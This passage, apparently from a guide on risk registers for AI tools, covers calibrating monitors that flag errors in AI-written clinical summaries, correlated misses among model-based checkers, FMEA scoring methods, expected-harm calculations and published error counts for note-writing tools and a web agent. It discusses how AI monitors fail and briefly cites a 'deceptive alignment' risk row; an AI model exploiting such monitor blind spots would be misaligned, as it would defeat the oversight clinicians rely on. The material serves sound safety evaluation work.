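| 0.9 | 5 | 6% |

CARE would choose 0.7 from these four. A threshold of 0.9 would also satisfy the limit but would produce more flags. The added 1 in the formula treats the next document as if the monitor had missed an error in it. If that document comes from the same mix as the other 99, it is no more likely than they are to contain a missed error, so the chance that it does is at most 15% on average.

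To catch omissions, CARE uses two scores for each sentence in the source, one for its importance and one for how likely it is to be missing from the summary, and highlights the sentence only if both are high enough. When the researchers set the importance threshold first and then added the second threshold without recalibrating, the share of omissions missed rose to between 19% and 50%, depending on the type of document. CARE therefore tests pairs of thresholds together, in a fixed order starting with the most cautious. It stops at the first pair that fails a statistical test and uses whichever passing pair highlights the least text. This gives 95% confidence that the average share of omissions missed is at most 15%. The test needs at least 19 labelled documents, because with fewer even a perfect result could be luck (0.85¹⁸ is still above 5%).

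Both methods stayed within the limit on average for all five types of document tested, from conversations with patients to biomedical articles. But the limit applies only to misses, and meeting it required a lot of checking for some documents. CARE highlighted 29% of the source sentences as possible omissions in doctor-patient conversations and 66% in one hospital's discharge records. The 66% came to about 236 sentences per patient, so many that a doctor might as well read the whole record.

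### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee is an average over all documents, so a monitor could meet the 15% limit overall and still miss far more errors in notes about children. Correct documents also count as successes. If only 10% of notes contained an invented statement, a monitor that never flagged anything would meet the 15% limit.

A team that wants to limit the share of real errors its monitor misses should therefore calibrate the monitor only on documents that contain the error. Even if the monitor misses none of them, the team needs at least 6 such documents for a limit of 15%, or 99 for a limit of 1%.

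The calibration documents also have to resemble the ones the monitor will see. When Bedi and colleagues set the threshold on short discharge records and applied it to long ones, the monitor missed at least one invention in 17.5% of the long ones, which is above the limit. Changing the summarising model can also increase how many sentences the monitor has to flag. After the team replaced Llama with GPT-5 and recalibrated, CARE had to flag 62% of the summary sentences for doctor–patient conversations to stay within the limit, up from 14%.

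The guarantee also depends on GPT-5's labels. Two clinicians independently labelled 46 of the documents, and CARE flagged 73 of the 83 unsupported sentences they identified (88%, counting each clinician's labels separately). It missed 6.7% of the omissions in the conversations by one clinician's labels and 21.0% by the other's. Neither figure is precise, because there were only 15 conversations, but the difference shows that the miss rate depends on who decides which omissions matter.

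GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini may also overlook the same errors. When the researchers simulated the worst case, the miss rate for the discharge records rose to 27%. Calibrating on clinicians' labels would remove this weakness but take more of their time.

### Whether the flags help reviewers

In a small trial, three clinicians completed 75 reviews of summaries, 37 with CARE's flags and 38 without. They highlighted important information that was missing and edited the summaries. They highlighted 50.4% of the omissions without the flags and 79.0% with them. A review took about 11 minutes with or without the flags.

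However, the 79.0% includes every omission that CARE flagged, even if the clinician ignored the flag. The clinicians themselves highlighted 60.3% of the omissions when they had flags, an increase that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). GPT-5 compared the summaries before and after editing and found that the omission rate had fallen by about 12 percentage points with or without CARE. The flags brought more omissions to the clinicians' attention, but there is no good evidence that they improved the final summaries.

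The clinicians also co-wrote the paper and used an earlier version of CARE. Only 17.7% of its omission flags matched an omission in GPT-5's labels. The clinicians' own highlights in the unassisted reviews matched slightly less often, at 15.2%, so many of the mismatches may reflect different opinions about what a summary should include.

In an error register, only the omissions that doctors correct before signing count towards detectability, so flags that they ignore add nothing.

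### Layered checks and shared errors

Suppose two monitors each catch 80% of missing allergies. If their misses are independent, both will miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If they miss exactly the same allergies, both will miss 20%, and the second monitor adds nothing. Between these extremes, for two monitors that each miss a share *m* of errors:

share missed by both = m² + ρm(1 − m)

Here ρ is the correlation between the monitors' misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if they are identical. In Zhou and Lin's study, the average correlation between models was 0.40 for changed numbers and 0.37 for changed names. With a correlation of 0.4, two monitors with 80% recall would both miss about 10% of errors, more than twice the 4% expected if their misses were independent. In a panel of three, all the models accepted the same false claim 3 times as often as expected under independence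 for changed numbers, and 18 times as often for changed names.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect, because the models often make the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine together provide about as much information as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or 2.2, independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right only 91% of the time. Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings, because the "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people, and people disagreed on many of the items.

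Several other studies found the same problem:

- Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, so better models may not make layered checks more independent.
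- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.
- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Typical figures for human forecasters are 0.1 to 0.3.

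A majority vote is also a poor way to combine monitors when missing an error is dangerous, because it discards errors that only one model noticed. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the Colombian questions, and pooling all the findings in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* raised the number of planted errors caught from 71 to 93. But 7 of the 100 errors were missed by all 11 systems on that paper's leaderboard. If the systems had missed errors independently, the chance of all 11 missing a given error would have been about 1 in 6,500.

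Pooling the monitors' findings also increases the number of false alarms. The table assumes two independent monitors, each with 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate, and drafts in which 1.5% of sentences are wrong.

| When to show a flag | Errors caught | Correct sentences flagged | Flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor flags the sentence | 80% | 10% | 11% |
| Either of two monitors flags it | 96% | 19% | 7% |
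| Both monitors flag it | 64% | 1% | 49% |

A team might show doctors a flag from either monitor when the error could kill, but require both monitors to flag a minor error before showing it. As part of the release decision, the team should decide how much of the doctors' time those flags are worth.

The best way to reduce shared misses is to give the checks different information. For example, a rule that uses the patient's last prescription could catch the misheard "fifty" that two models reading the same transcript would both miss. In Zhou and Lin's study, once the same three models had a trusted reference, they never all accepted the same changed number or name.

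The doctor also checks the note, but she may miss some of the same errors as the monitor. Suppose the team plants 100 missing allergies, and the monitor flags 80. If doctors restored 30% of the other 20, as they did without a monitor, 14 would still be missing. But the monitor may miss mainly allergies that patients mumbled, which doctors also tend to forget, so perhaps doctors restore only 2 and 18 are still missing. If they also dismiss a tenth of the correct flags, another 8 stay missing, for a total of 26, almost twice the 14 expected from the separate tests. The team can measure this only by running the planted errors through the monitor and the doctor's review together, then checking the signed notes.

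## Turning the ratings into a decision

Once a team has rated each error type for severity, occurrence and detectability, it has to decide what to fix first and whether to release the tool. Engineers have traditionally combined the three ratings into one score. A team with measured error rates can do better by calculating expected harm, as long as it sets separate limits for errors that could kill.

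### The risk priority number

In a traditional FMEA, the team rates each error's severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10, where a detection rating of 10 means the error is hardest to detect. The team multiplies the three ratings to get the *risk priority number* (RPN) and starts with the errors that have the highest RPNs.

An error that may kill but is rare and easy to detect could score 10 × 2 × 2 = 40. A barely noticeable error that is more common and harder to detect could also score 2 × 4 × 5 = 40. Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, gives a more extreme example from the car industry's own scales. Two faults that each affect one car in three score 360: a dangerous one that tests have a fair chance of finding before production, and a flaw in fit and finish that no test will find.

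The RPN goes wrong because its ratings are ranks, which show the order of two errors but not how far apart they are. Suppose an occurrence rating of 2 stands for one error in 10,000 notes, and 4 for one in 100. An error rated 4 is then 100 times as common as one rated 2, but its RPN is only twice as high if the other two ratings are the same. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) adds that the same small change in a rating can change the score by very different amounts. Raising severity from 9 to 10 adds 1 point if the other two ratings are both 1, and 100 points if they are both 10.

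According to Quality Digest, the older car-industry method required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN. This safeguard prevents the worst mistakes, but the team still has to rank everything else by a number with no clear meaning.

Wheeler suggests rating severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 5, then sorting by them in that order. This uses only the order of the ratings, but any difference in severity outweighs the other two. A fatal error that almost never happens and that everyone notices (5, 1, 1) would come before a serious one that happens constantly and that nobody notices (4, 5, 5).

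### Action Priority

Car-part suppliers used to rate their products on different tables for European and North American customers, according to VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023). The joint handbook of 2019 gave them a single set of tables and replaced the RPN with *Action Priority*. The team looks up its three ratings in a table, which gives a priority of High, Medium or Low. Severity has the most influence on the result and detection the least.

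According to Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, a High result means the team must act or write down a strong reason why the existing measures are enough. For Medium, it should do one or the other, and for Low, it doesn't need to do either. Ratings of 10, 6 and 2 give High, while ratings of 2, 6 and 10 give Low, although both sets have an RPN of 120.

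However, the table doesn't separate the two errors that scored 40, because it rates both as Low. The priority of the one that may kill depends heavily on its detection rating. If that rating rises from 2 to 5, the priority becomes Medium, and at 7 it becomes High. A team that guesses the rating can therefore justify not acting on an error that may kill. Omitted allergies, which doctors restore only 30% of the time, would get a poor detection rating and so probably a High priority.

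Barsalou also compared the workload by generating 10,000 random combinations of ratings. About 32% were High and 51% had an RPN of at least 100, so a team that acts only on High has less to do than one that uses the RPN cutoff. Acting on both High and Medium would cover about 53%, slightly more than the cutoff does. Real ratings aren't random, so a real team's percentages will differ.

### Severity-by-frequency matrices

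A *risk matrix* is a grid with severity on one axis and frequency on the other. Each cell has a level such as low, medium or high. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats an example based on a US military matrix. One fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both get the top frequency rating, so the matrix ranks the second leak higher for its larger spills. But the first leak loses 840 ounces (52.5 pounds) a week, more than five times as much as the second.

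Such reversals are most likely when severe errors are rare and mild ones common, as in most error registers. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a matrix can then do worse than ranking at random. Suppose a matrix calls an error frequent above 5 cases per 1,000 notes, and severe above 5 days of illness per case:

| Error | Cases per 1,000 notes | Days of illness per case | Level in the matrix | Total days |
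|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 0.5 | Medium (frequent, mild) | 3.5 |
| B | 4 | 4 | Low (infrequent, mild) | 16 |
| C | 0.5 | 7 | Medium (infrequent, severe) | 3.5 |

The matrix puts B last, although it does more than four times as much harm as either of the others.

The top category usually has no upper limit, so it can put very different harms together. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* describes an oil-industry matrix in which a $20 million loss would fall into the same category as a $50 billion one. In the NHS severity table, "catastrophic" likewise covers both a fault that kills two patients and one that kills 200.

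A matrix can still help a team discuss an idea before they have any data, which is how Saxena and colleagues use theirs. They suggest that rare but severe errors may be acceptable. That depends on how rare and how severe the errors are, which a three-level grid can't show.

### Calculating expected residual harm

A team that has measured its rates can multiply real quantities instead of ranks:

expected residual harm = N × Σ oᵢ(1 − dᵢ)hᵢ

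Here *N* is the number of uses, and Σ means the sum over all error types. For each type, *o* is its occurrence per use, *d* its detectability, and *h* the average harm from one residual error. The team then adds the cost of checking and false alarms. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (Gutfraind and Bier, 2025) gives the general form used in risk analysis, which is each event's frequency times its consequence, summed over all events.

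*h* has to include the chance that the rest of the harm pathway happens, whereas the severity rating is based on the worst case. If one missing allergy in 100 leads to a reaction, and the average reaction takes away 200 days of healthy life (because a few are fatal), then *h* is 2 days.

In this invented example, a tool writes notes for 100,000 consultations a year. Patients mention an allergy in 5,000 of them, and the tool omits 2% of those allergies.

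| Error type | Errors in drafts | Corrected by doctors | Residual errors | Average harm | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted allergy | 100 | 30% | 70 | 2 days | 140 days |
| Wrong dose | 300 | 60% | 120 | 1 day | 120 days |
| Wrong date for next visit | 1,000 | 80% | 200 | 0.2 days | 40 days |

The total is 300 days of healthy life a year. The most common error does the least harm, and a team that counted only errors in drafts would have fixed it first.

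### When the ranking flips

The 30% for allergies came from 12 corrections of 40 planted errors, with an interval of 17% to 47%. The team should repeat the calculation across that range:

| Allergies that doctors restore | Expected harm from omitted allergies | Compared with wrong doses (120 days) |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 166 days | Worse |
| 30% | 140 days | Worse |
| 40% | 120 days | Equal |
| 47% | 106 days | Less bad |

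The ranking flips at 40%, well inside the interval, so the test doesn't show which of the two errors is worse. The team should fix both or plant more errors. The wrong dates are a clearer case because, if the 80% also came from 40 planted errors, the interval would start at 64%, and even at 64% the harm would be only 72 days.

The other estimates need the same treatment. The occurrence of omitted allergies could be anywhere from 0.7% to 4.3%, which would put the harm between 49 and 301 days. The value of *h* may be even less certain. It makes sense to spend the next week of testing on whichever estimate could change the decision.

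*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) shows such a check on a larger scale. It simulates AI review of payments in the US food-assistance programme and counts how many jurisdictions would reach a target error rate. If reviewers correct 60% of the real errors that AI flags, 17 jurisdictions would reach the target with AI review alone, and 24 would if staff also carry out ordinary reviews. If reviewers correct all of them, the figures rise to 21 and 27. According to the study, AI review does nothing about the types of error it can't detect, even if it detects all the others perfectly. In the formula, those types need their own rows with a detectability of zero for that check.

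### What checking costs

In the earlier breakdown, showing doctors a list of allergies from the recording raised detectability from 30% to 57%. Omitted allergies would then cause 86 days of illness instead of 140. If doctors spent ten seconds on the list in every note, that would take 278 hours a year, or about five hours for each day of illness prevented.

Showing the list only when software detects a mention of an allergy would take much less time. The 5,000 real mentions would take 14 hours. If the software also raised false alarms in 10% of the other notes, those would take another 26 hours. The total of 40 hours is about 45 minutes per day of illness prevented, although any allergies the software missed would reduce the benefit. The clinic still has to decide whether preventing a day of illness is worth that much of a doctor's time.

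Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a general rule. A human review is worthwhile if:

chance of an error before review > chance of an error after review + (cost of review / loss from an error)

An experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026) used figures of this kind. An AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, received drafts of company accounts with instructions that counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. A full check took 27 minutes, so it saved time on average if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error (27/600). The model usually checked everything or nothing, and it switched between the two near that error rate.

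The 4.5% threshold holds only if a full check finds every error. If the check found only 30% of them, as doctors did with the allergies, it would be worth doing only when the error rate was above 15% (4.5% / 0.3). Weak checks are therefore hard to justify for rare errors unless those errors are very harmful.

A tool can also reduce the checking people must do by marking where its output is uncertain. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested 72 combinations of model, task and set-up on financial documents. In 57, the tool gave at least one fully correct answer of the kind a buyer might see in a demonstration, but only 32 met a stricter standard that included accuracy over repeated runs. The paper also calculated how much output a person must check to keep remaining errors below 1%. Without confidence ratings, a person had to check all of it. When the tool cited its sources and rated its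 confidence, the share fell to 49%, although 3 of 20 combinations then exceeded the 1% limit. Most of the documents were synthetic and cleaner than real ones, so a real office would probably have to check more.

### Why rare catastrophes need their own limit

Adding up harm lets improvements in small errors offset a dangerous one. Lonkar proves that any weighted average has this flaw. Suppose critical facts carry 10% of the weight. A system that gets every critical fact wrong and everything else right scores 90%, which beats a system that gets 85% right in every category. Lonkar recommends using averages only to compare systems that have already stayed within a separate limit for each critical error.

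The second reason is that the formula works badly for errors nobody has seen. In the earlier occurrence table, a pilot found no notes in the wrong patient's record in 3,000 tries. A rate of zero would give zero expected harm, but the upper limit on the rate is 0.1%, or 100 notes a year. If those notes did an average of 5 days of harm each and nobody caught them, the total would be 500 days, which could be more than the other three rows combined.

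An average also doesn't show whether the harm happens all at once or over time. The faulty update that triples every dose might have the same expected harm as scattered mistakes over ten years, but it could injure dozens of patients in one afternoon. The team should therefore set a limit on how many people one fault can reach, as well as how often it occurs.

### When nobody knows the rates

For some errors, a team can't estimate the rate or can't list the possible events. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* argues that the extreme criticality score in its "deceptive alignment" row justifies significant investment in measuring and reducing the risk. That is reasonable, but a score built on guesses can't show how much investment is enough or what to build.

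Gutfraind and Bier suggest borrowing from fields such as nuclear engineering, which protect against failures without first estimating their probability. They sort more than 100 strategies into five groups: sturdier design, detection and response, systematic searches for hazards, defence against adversaries, and planning in stages. Several would suit the clinic-note tool:

- *Safety margin:* engineers build lifts to carry more than their rated load. The tool could leave a dose blank unless the recording clearly matches the patient's prescription.
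- *Fail-safe design:* if the sound quality drops, the tool produces no draft and tells the doctor to write the note herself.
- *Firebreak:* the tool can write only to the record that was open when the recording began, so a mix-up can't spread to other patients.
- *Layered defence:* the doctor, a fixed rule and the pharmacist each check the dose, although they may all miss the same errors.
- *Staged prototyping:* a new version goes to one clinic for two weeks before the others receive it.

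These measures can work against errors that nobody has predicted. A firebreak, for example, limits the damage from a mix-up whatever caused it. But nobody can calculate how much safety each measure adds, so a team may adopt too many or too few. There is also little direct evidence that they work for AI. Gutfraind and Bier cite a project on reducing a language model's hallucinations in which reviewers judged 15% of the strategies on the list to be both new to the project and highly promising. That figure doesn't measure how many hallucinations the strategies prevented. Gutfraind and Bier expect probabilities to become more useful as data accumulate.

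### Controllability in car safety

Car makers also use a method from the ISO 26262 standard to decide how carefully they must develop a part. They rate each hazardous situation for severity, exposure (how often or how long drivers are in that situation) and controllability (the ability of the people at risk to react correctly and in time). The sum of the three ranks determines a safety level from A to D, and D has the strictest requirements.

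Adding the ranks is easier to defend than multiplying them because, as Krisper notes, the scales are logarithmic. If each step multiplies the quantity by the same factor, such as ten, adding ranks amounts to multiplying the underlying quantities. But the ratings are open to argument. An exposure of 2 means "a few times a year" for most drivers, and 3 means "once a month or more often" for an average driver, so it isn't clear where six times a year belongs. According to Krisper, moving a borderline part from D to C halves the development effort, which gives a manufacturer a strong reason to prefer the lower rating.

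Controllability, like detectability, depends on someone noticing a problem and acting in time, but it applies later. A driver brakes after the fault has affected the car, while a doctor corrects the draft before it affects anyone. A team can use the idea by asking who could still prevent the injury once a faulty note is in the record. The patient allergic to penicillin could prevent it if the second doctor told her the name of the drug, but not if she were unconscious.

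The rating is traditionally based on an attentive driver. That assumption is weaker when the car steers itself, because the driver has less reason to watch the road. Similarly, doctors who have signed hundreds of correct drafts have less reason to check the next one carefully.

### Choosing a response

Each possible response changes a different part of the formula.

| Response | What it changes | Example | How it can fail |
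|---|---|---|---|
| Redesign the tool | Occurrence | Extract allergies in a separate step before drafting the note | The new version makes new errors |
| Narrow the use | Number of uses | Switch the tool off for visits with an interpreter | Staff find a way to use it anyway |
| Add a check | Detectability | Show the allergies from the recording beside the draft | Doctors stop looking at the list |
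| Make the action reversible | Harm | Hold referral letters for a day so that the doctor can withdraw them | Nobody notices the error within the day |
| Do not release | All of them | Keep typing the notes | The errors in typed notes continue |

When a redesign is available, it is usually better than adding a check, which takes time in every use and helps less if people get bored. Teams often add a check first because it doesn't require changing the product.

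Severity is the hardest rating to change. Barsalou gives the example of a university that was planning new housing and worried about high renovation costs. It chose interior rooms whose layout it could easily change, which lowered the severity rating from 7 to 3. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be moving files to a recoverable folder instead of deleting them.

The team should do the same calculation for the existing way of working. If patients lose 400 days of healthy life a year with typed notes and would lose 300 with the tool, rejecting the tool would also do harm. The clinic might still reasonably refuse it if it would cause more fatal reactions.

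A release can also be partial. Lonkar describes four possible outcomes: research only, use with a person checking the critical facts, automatic processing of specified low-risk items, and automatic processing within a defined scope. A clinic could let the tool file appointment dates automatically while a doctor still confirms every dose.

### Setting release criteria in advance

A *release criterion* is a limit that the tool must meet for one error type before it goes into use, and Microsoft is among the companies whose internal rules ask for such criteria. The team should set the limits before it sees the test results, because otherwise it will be tempted to choose ones that the tool already meets. These are invented criteria for the clinic-note tool:

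| Error type | Limit | Test | If the tool fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted allergy | Upper 95% limit below 1% of signed notes where the patient mentioned one | At most 4 omissions in 1,000 such notes | No release |
| Note in the wrong record | No known way for it to happen | Attempts to force a mix-up, then a pilot that stops at the first case | No release |
| Wrong date for next visit | 0.5% of signed notes | At most 10 in 2,000 notes | Release only if reception staff confirm dates |

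The first limit might come from an audit showing that doctors who type their notes forget 1% of allergies. It applies to signed notes because these include the effect of the doctor's review. The criterion uses the upper confidence limit, as Lonkar recommends for critical errors, so that a small sample can't pass by luck. The observed rate is enough for the wrong dates, which do little harm.

The tool is far from meeting the first criterion. It omits 2% of allergies and doctors restore 30% of those, which leaves 1.4% missing. Showing the allergy list on screen would reduce this to 0.86%. Although that is below 1%, the tool would still have only about a 7% chance of passing, because it would typically leave eight or nine omissions in 1,000 notes. If a redesign also cut omissions in the drafts to 0.5%, the chance of passing would be about 93%. Calculating this beforehand can help the team avoid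 a long test that the tool would almost certainly fail.

More criteria require more data. By the rule of three, a team that finds no errors of one type in about 3,000 notes can be 95% confident that the rate of that error is below 0.1%. To be 95% confident in ten such limits at once, the team needs about 5,300 notes without any of the ten errors.

Repeated attempts also weaken a criterion. A tool that omits exactly 1% of allergies has about a 3% chance of passing the first test by luck. If the team keeps making changes that don't help and retesting on new notes, the tool has about a one in four chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The team should therefore test its repairs on one set of recordings and save another for a single final test. It should also log every attempt, so that whoever approves the release knows how many there were.

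Lonkar would require a new approval after any change, even one to the checks or their thresholds. He also wants a way to stop the tool at once and return to the last approved version. The clinic's plan should name who can do this on a Saturday night, and doctors should have practised writing notes without the tool.

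## Two worked examples: a tool that writes clinic notes and an agent that uses the web

A draft clinic note has no effect until a doctor signs it, but an agent that uses the web can send an email or place an order within seconds. Developers and researchers have published error counts for both kinds of system that are detailed enough to fill in part of an error register for each and to show which entries are still missing.

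### Counting errors in AI-written notes

Tortus AI, a company with its own note-writing tool, built a platform called CREOLA on which doctors mark errors in AI-written notes. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), who all worked for Tortus, used it to check 450 notes. They used a 2023 version of GPT-4, so the error rates are out of date, but the patterns in the counts are still instructive.

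The team ran 18 experiments with 25 consultations each, mostly mock visits to a family doctor, and changed the prompt or workflow between experiments. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against its transcript, and every sentence of the transcript against the note. A senior clinician settled disagreements. The doctors called an error major if, left uncorrected, it could change the diagnosis or treatment.

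They found 191 sentences with hallucinations: 82 fabrications, 56 negations of relevant facts, 33 mix-ups of unrelated topics and 20 invented causes. They also found 1,712 omissions.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Published rate | 1.47% of note sentences | 3.45% of transcript sentences |
| Number rated major | 84 (44%) | 286 (17%) |
| Major errors as a share of those sentences | 0.65% | 0.58% |
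| All errors per note | 0.42 | 3.80 |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

The published hallucination rate is a share of the sentences in the notes, while the omission rate is a share of the sentences in the transcripts. A transcript had about 110 sentences and a note about 29, so the same number of errors gives a rate almost four times lower when divided by transcript sentences. Major hallucinations therefore have a slightly higher published rate than major omissions, even though there were more than three times as many major omissions per note.

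Asgari and colleagues stress that a hallucination is more likely to be major than an omission. That is useful to a doctor who has just found an error, but a team deciding what to fix first needs the total number of major errors, and more of those are omissions.

The averages combine experiments with different setups, so they don't describe any one product. In one experiment clinicians wrote the notes themselves, and in another the model repaired notes that already contained errors. In a third, the model extracted a list of facts from the transcript before writing the note. Those 25 notes contained 25 major hallucinations and 47 major omissions, compared with 4 and 24 for a structured prompt without the extra step. That experiment produced 30% of all the major hallucinations in the study. Newer models may handle the extra step better, but a team that plans to extract allergies separately should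 check the finished notes as well as the list.

### What "no major omissions" means in 25 notes

Other changes helped. Over four experiments with notes in a fixed format, the team added writing rules, such as always recording whether the patient has drug allergies and keeping important negative findings. Major omissions fell from 61 to 0, and minor ones from 130 to 54. The final version also produced two major hallucinations.

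A sample of 25 notes is too small to show that major omissions have become rare. Finding none in 25 puts the upper limit on the rate of major omissions at 11% by the exact form of the rule of three, or about 1,100 notes in 10,000. The real limit is probably higher, because the team refined its prompts on the same consultations it used to score them.

Asgari and colleagues also conclude that their best versions made fewer errors than people do. They rely on an older study, in which notes written by people averaged one error and four omissions. The final version did clearly better, with 0.12 hallucinations and 2.2 omissions per note. But when the team had its own clinicians write notes from transcripts, the clinicians hallucinated slightly more than the model and omitted less. This second comparison is more informative because the same team applied the same definitions to both, and it suggests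 that omissions were still the model's weak point.

The study's likelihood scale shows why a register should keep the counts. The scale rates an error "medium" if it appears in 10% to 60% of notes, so an error could fall from 55% of notes to 11% without a change in its rating.

### What a doctor's review would leave behind

The study didn't test whether doctors would catch these errors before signing. A team can make a rough estimate using catch rates from the CARE trial, in which three clinicians looked for omissions in medical summaries with and without software flags. The table applies those rates to the average of 64 major omissions per 100 notes, and to the upper limit of 11 affected notes per 100 for the best version (assuming one omission in each).

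| Review | Share caught | Left per 100 notes, average | Left per 100 notes, upper limit for best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 64 | 11 |
| Clinician alone | 50.4% | 32 | 6 |
| Clinician with flags, counting what she marks herself | 60.3% | 25 | 4 |
| Clinician with flags, if she acts on every correct flag | 79.0% | 13 | 2 |

Unaided review would halve the omissions, but the remaining 32 would still outnumber the major hallucinations in the unreviewed drafts (19 per 100 notes). The difference between 25 and 13 depends entirely on whether doctors act on the flags, so a clinic that buys such software should first measure whether they do.

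The borrowed rates could be too high or too low. Doctors can remember the visit, and they may catch major omissions more often than the clinicians in CARE caught the average omission. But those clinicians had the source documents in front of them, were looking for omissions, and got credit for omissions they marked but didn't correct.

### Errors that the tool's own users reported

A pilot by Taylor and colleagues gives a newer set of rates, although its notes date from July and August 2024 and today's models are much stronger. Thirty-one physicians volunteered to use a tool that recorded their consultations and drafted the notes. They created 7,545 notes and rated 356, usually on the day of the visit.

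| Error | Notes affected | Notes where the physician rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 for potential harm |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 (2.0%) |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| Something said in the visit but wrongly included or attributed | 33 (9.3%) | 5 (1.4%) |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 (0.6%) |

Nineteen notes (5.3%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 8%) had at least one serious error, and some had more than one kind. At that rate, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts would have contained a serious error.

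In this pilot, serious hallucinations slightly outnumbered serious omissions, whereas the doctors who worked through transcripts for Asgari and colleagues found far more major omissions than major hallucinations. Differences in the tools and the definitions of severity may explain much of this, but how the two teams found errors probably matters too. The physicians in the pilot judged drafts of their own notes, a median of about four hours after the visit. They could see invented sentences in the draft but had to rely on memory to notice omissions.

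The pilot's omission rate is therefore a minimum, because physicians couldn't report the omissions they overlooked.

A team can estimate how many omissions the physicians overlooked by having someone else compare a sample of the rated notes with the recordings. Suppose the reviewer finds omissions in 20 notes, and the physicians had reported omissions in 12 of those. The physicians' reporting rate is then 60%, so a reported omission rate of 18% of notes would correspond to a real rate of about 30%. The survey is easy to copy, since physicians took a median of 38 seconds to enter their ratings.

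Of the 960 notes in the pilot with usable data on editing, 143 (14.9%) entered the record unchanged. If unedited drafts had serious errors as often as the rest, about 60 of the 7,545 notes would have entered the record with a serious error that nobody had corrected. The true number could be lower, because good drafts need less editing, or higher, because a physician may fix a comma and overlook a missing diagnosis. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another, so a clinic can't assume that everyone reviews in the same way. Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking the share of unedited notes over time as a sign of falling vigilance.

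Hospitals can also have people who didn't write the notes keep checking them after the tool is released. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026) describes this kind of checking at Guy's and St Thomas' Hospital in London, where clinical staff and a language model both assess AI-written summaries in live use.

### Experts' scores for detectability

*Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026), a study at the Geneva University Hospitals, adapted FMECA, a version of FMEA that also ranks failures by criticality, to AI-written discharge summaries. Eight experts from several disciplines listed 14 failure modes and wrote five-point scales for occurrence, severity and detectability. Reviewers then applied them to 36 summaries that the open model GPT-OSS 120B had written from real records.

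Agreement between reviewers improved from the first round to the second, reaching "moderate-to-substantial" for identifying failure modes and "good" for scoring severity and detectability. The reviewers found the framework easy to use, giving it an average usability score of 79 out of 100. A hospital could reasonably use the list and the scales as a starting point.

However, agreement on detectability doesn't show that the scores are right. If all the reviewers wrongly believe that a doctor would spot a missing allergy, they will all give it the same reassuring score. Reviewers can also score only the errors they have found, so the errors that are hardest to notice may get no score. And the 36 summaries came from only four patients, so an error type that appears only with, say, an interpreter or a kidney transplant may never have had a chance to occur.

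A seeded-error test would show whether the scores are useful. The team could plant ten examples of each failure mode, ask doctors to review the summaries at their normal speed, and compare the catch rates with the scores. If the failure modes rank in a similar order on both measures, later teams could use expert scores for minor errors and run experiments only for dangerous ones.

### An error register for the clinic-note tool

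The counts in this register come from the published studies, and the causes, pathways and responses are suggestions for the clinic in the running example.

| | Omitted history, medicine or allergy | Reversed statement | Wrong medicine instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | The model drops a passing remark when it condenses the visit | The model adds or loses a "not" | The model simplifies an instruction that had a condition attached |
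| Harm pathway | The next doctor prescribes without knowing the fact | A colleague follows a plan that contradicts what the doctor said | The patient takes the medicine for too long, or stops too soon |
| Severity | Can kill | Can kill | Depends on the drug; can kill |
| Occurrence | About 100 major cases in 450 notes; none in the best version's 25 (upper limit 11%) | 56 cases in 450 notes, major and minor together | Physicians gave examples but no separate count |
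| Detectability | About 50%, borrowed from CARE | Not measured | Not measured |
| Response | Show the doctor a list taken from the recording; plant omissions and test again | Compare every negative statement in the plan with the transcript | Show the doctor's own words beside the instruction |

Reversed statements are worth testing for early, even though they are less common than omissions. Asgari et al. found them mostly in the plan, which tells colleagues and patients what to do. A reader who wasn't at the visit can't tell which version is true.

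### Thirteen mistakes in 100 tasks

In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that viewed web pages as screenshots and used the pages by clicking and typing. The *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI first ran the model without safeguards on 100 tasks like those the company expected from users, such as shopping and managing email.

| Result | Tasks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
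| A mistake that caused some nuisance | 13 | 7% to 21% |
| A mistake that the user could undo within a few minutes | 8 | 4% to 15% |
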